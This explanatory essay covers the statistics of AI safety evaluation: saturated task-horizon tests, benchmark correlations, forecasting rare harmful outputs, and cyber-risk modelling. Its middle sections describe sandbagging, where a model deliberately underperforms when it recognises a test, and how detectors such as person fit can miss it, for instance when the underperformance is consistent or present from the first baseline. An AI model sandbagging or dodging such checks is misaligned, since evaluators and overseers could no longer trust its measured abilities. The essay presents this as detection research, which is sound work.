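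At the same time, the tests stopped being hard enough. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the cap. With only six tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence, and its performance on longer tasks is untested. AISI's curves therefore have no reliable upper limit for this model. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons.

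A model could also do worse on purpose when it recognises a test, a behaviour known as sandbagging. If it failed every difficult item, the results would look like an ordinary breakdown point at a lower difficulty. More testing under the same conditions would not correct this underestimate.

### What safety benchmarks measure

In a study of more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for statistical signs of sandbagging. They counted the safe answer as correct, which meant refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one or telling the truth, depending on the benchmark.

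The three factors behind the scores were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, largely measure the same thing, with a correlation of 0.89. Both have a correlation of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful.

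Averaging these three benchmarks would therefore combine two scores that rise when a model refuses more with one that falls. A model that refuses everything would score 100%, 100% and 0%, which gives the same 67% average as a model that responds correctly two thirds of the time on each.

The researchers also built three shorter tests of 25 questions each to estimate the three factors, and tried them on models not used to choose the questions. For refusal strictness, the typical error was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random questions. For contextual harm, the gain was negligible (0.065 against 0.067). On three of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Short tests are useful for frequent checks during training, but not for finding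 rare failures.

To test for sandbagging, the researchers instructed models to be unusually cautious, either throughout the test or only on some questions. Person fit, which flags unlikely patterns of right and wrong answers, caught at least 90% of the models that were cautious on some questions. It caught only 35% of those that were cautious throughout, because they looked like ordinary models with a higher score. Comparing a model's score with its own past score caught 84% of the models that were cautious throughout. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of all altered runs.

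Person fit also flagged 10% of unaltered models, by design. If one model in 100 were sandbagging selectively and person fit caught 90% of them, only about 8% of the flagged models would be sandbagging, so a flag is a reason to look more closely.

Individual answers can identify a model even when its scores match another model's. A 40-question test could distinguish all but 41 of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The models in those 41 pairs had matching abilities but still disagreed on a median of 1,052 questions. In another test, 500 answers from each of 16 online services were enough to identify 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them. Such a check could reveal that a company had replaced the model an evaluator tested.

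All of this measures behaviour, not capability. A model may refuse to help with attacks it could carry out, or agree to help with attacks that are beyond its ability. The sandbagging experiment has the same limit, because the altered models hid unsafe answers rather than pretending to lack a skill. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that models trained to vary their behaviour would probably be harder to catch than models that follow an instruction. Comparing a model with its past scores can't help if it was already underperforming when the first scores were recorded.

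### Forecasting rare outcomes

What the public can do with a model depends on its behaviour as well as its capability. A model that nearly always refuses a harmful request may still comply occasionally, and a popular service answers billions of requests a day, far more than any developer can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way for Anthropic to estimate these rare failures from small samples.

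Their starting point is that a request which fails once may still have a small chance of working. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. If n requests have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the retry formula with a different probability for each attempt. Most of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, so the researchers forecast the highest probabilities in a larger sample.

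To do this, the researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the score that marks the top 1/n of requests rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend it to larger n.

As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the top 0.1% have at least a 1% chance. The straight line then means that −log p shrinks by a third every time n grows tenfold.

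| Requests, n | −log p | Probability for the top 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% (forecast) |

The developer would expect the most effective of 100,000 requests to produce a harmful answer about one time in eight, even though the test might not have produced any.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

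The method assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same source. But a determined attacker will change approach after each failure and may find a kind of request that the sample didn't contain. The forecasts also relied mostly on probabilities that the researchers could calculate from the model in a single pass. An attack that takes an agent five hours has no such shortcut, so estimating a 0.1% success rate would take thousands of complete runs.

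### From the hardest task solved to an estimate of harm

Risk depends on how many people try and how much damage they do, as well as on the success rate. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) is an early attempt to connect benchmark results to risk. It uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from competitions, and ranks each challenge by how long the first human team took to solve it. Experts then estimated how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malicious software with the help of a model that could solve challenges up to a given level. Their baseline without AI was 25%, and they expected early 2025 models to raise the likelihood of success by 5% to 10%.

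The hardest task a model solves is a kind of breakdown point, but it depends on what counts as solving. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 12 hard challenges, it has a 46% chance of solving at least one. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of Google DeepMind's 12 hard challenges, and by that measure it had reached the top tier. The expert study avoids this problem when it places real models on its scale by counting only challenges they solve consistently. That makes the measure steadier but leaves out occasional successes that an attacker can exploit.

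Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine types of attack. They break each attack into steps and multiply four quantities:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how benchmark results enter this calculation. In its method, researchers first estimate each quantity for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if a model reached a certain benchmark result. The final estimate is a spread of possible values, produced by combining thousands of random draws from the experts' ranges.

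Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 7%, the damage rises to $70 million. If it instead leaves the success rate at 5% but doubles both the number of groups and the attempts each group makes, the damage rises to $200 million. A model that makes existing attacks cheaper can therefore greatly increase harm without getting past any new bottleneck.

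Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four quantities alone drove the increase, and AI didn't consistently help either amateurs or skilled attackers more. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chance of success, and their estimates spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. Breakdown points are therefore most informative about the chance of success, which was already the least uncertain of the four quantities.

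The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Nine experts gave estimates for only one of the scenarios. Language models simulating experts supplied the rest, and one human expert reviewed them. The hardest Cybench task a model solves also no longer distinguishes between the strongest models. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the benchmark by spring 2026.

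### Ruling a danger out and showing that it exists

A single genuine success shows that a model can do something under the test conditions, while failures can only put an upper bound on its success rate. If a model fails all ten attempts at a cyber range, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

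Closing that gap by repetition alone takes many test runs. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with a given number of attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, an evaluator needs to make about 58 times as many attempts and have all of them fail. For an attacker with 300 attempts, that is about 17,500 test runs.

It is easier to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability when the model fails by a wide margin. If it fails even an easy version of a step needed for an attack, with a large budget, good tools and help from a person, it is very unlikely to manage the hard version alone. A breakdown point is much more useful than an average in this case because it shows how far the model is from what the attack requires. The evaluator still has to show that the step is necessary and that attackers can't complete it without the model.

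OpenAI's statements about its Astra model in 2026 show the difference between failing to rule out a dangerous capability and having evidence of it. The company's safety framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can independently develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had concluded from tests and expert assessments that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". In September, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, the company said it now believed that the model met the threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards before release.

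If this is the same Astra that Irregular tested, as seems likely, it reached OpenAI's highest level of concern without solving any Elite challenges, the top tier of Irregular's test. A developer who waited for a model to solve one would have acted too late by OpenAI's standard.

Evidence that a danger exists has limits too. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model broke into Zero Energy, a test network, in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. These results imply a true success rate of at least 78% on that network, at 95% confidence. But no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The model's safeguards were also off, so the result is weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released version.

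*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Once a model completes the whole chain, its breakdown point on that test provides no further information. The remaining uncertainty is about defenders, safeguards and how many people will attempt an attack. No published study appears to have checked whether breakdown points or average scores better predict which models attackers use successfully. The case for breakdown points in this field still rests on simulated attacks and on the reasoning that an attack needs every step in the chain to succeed.
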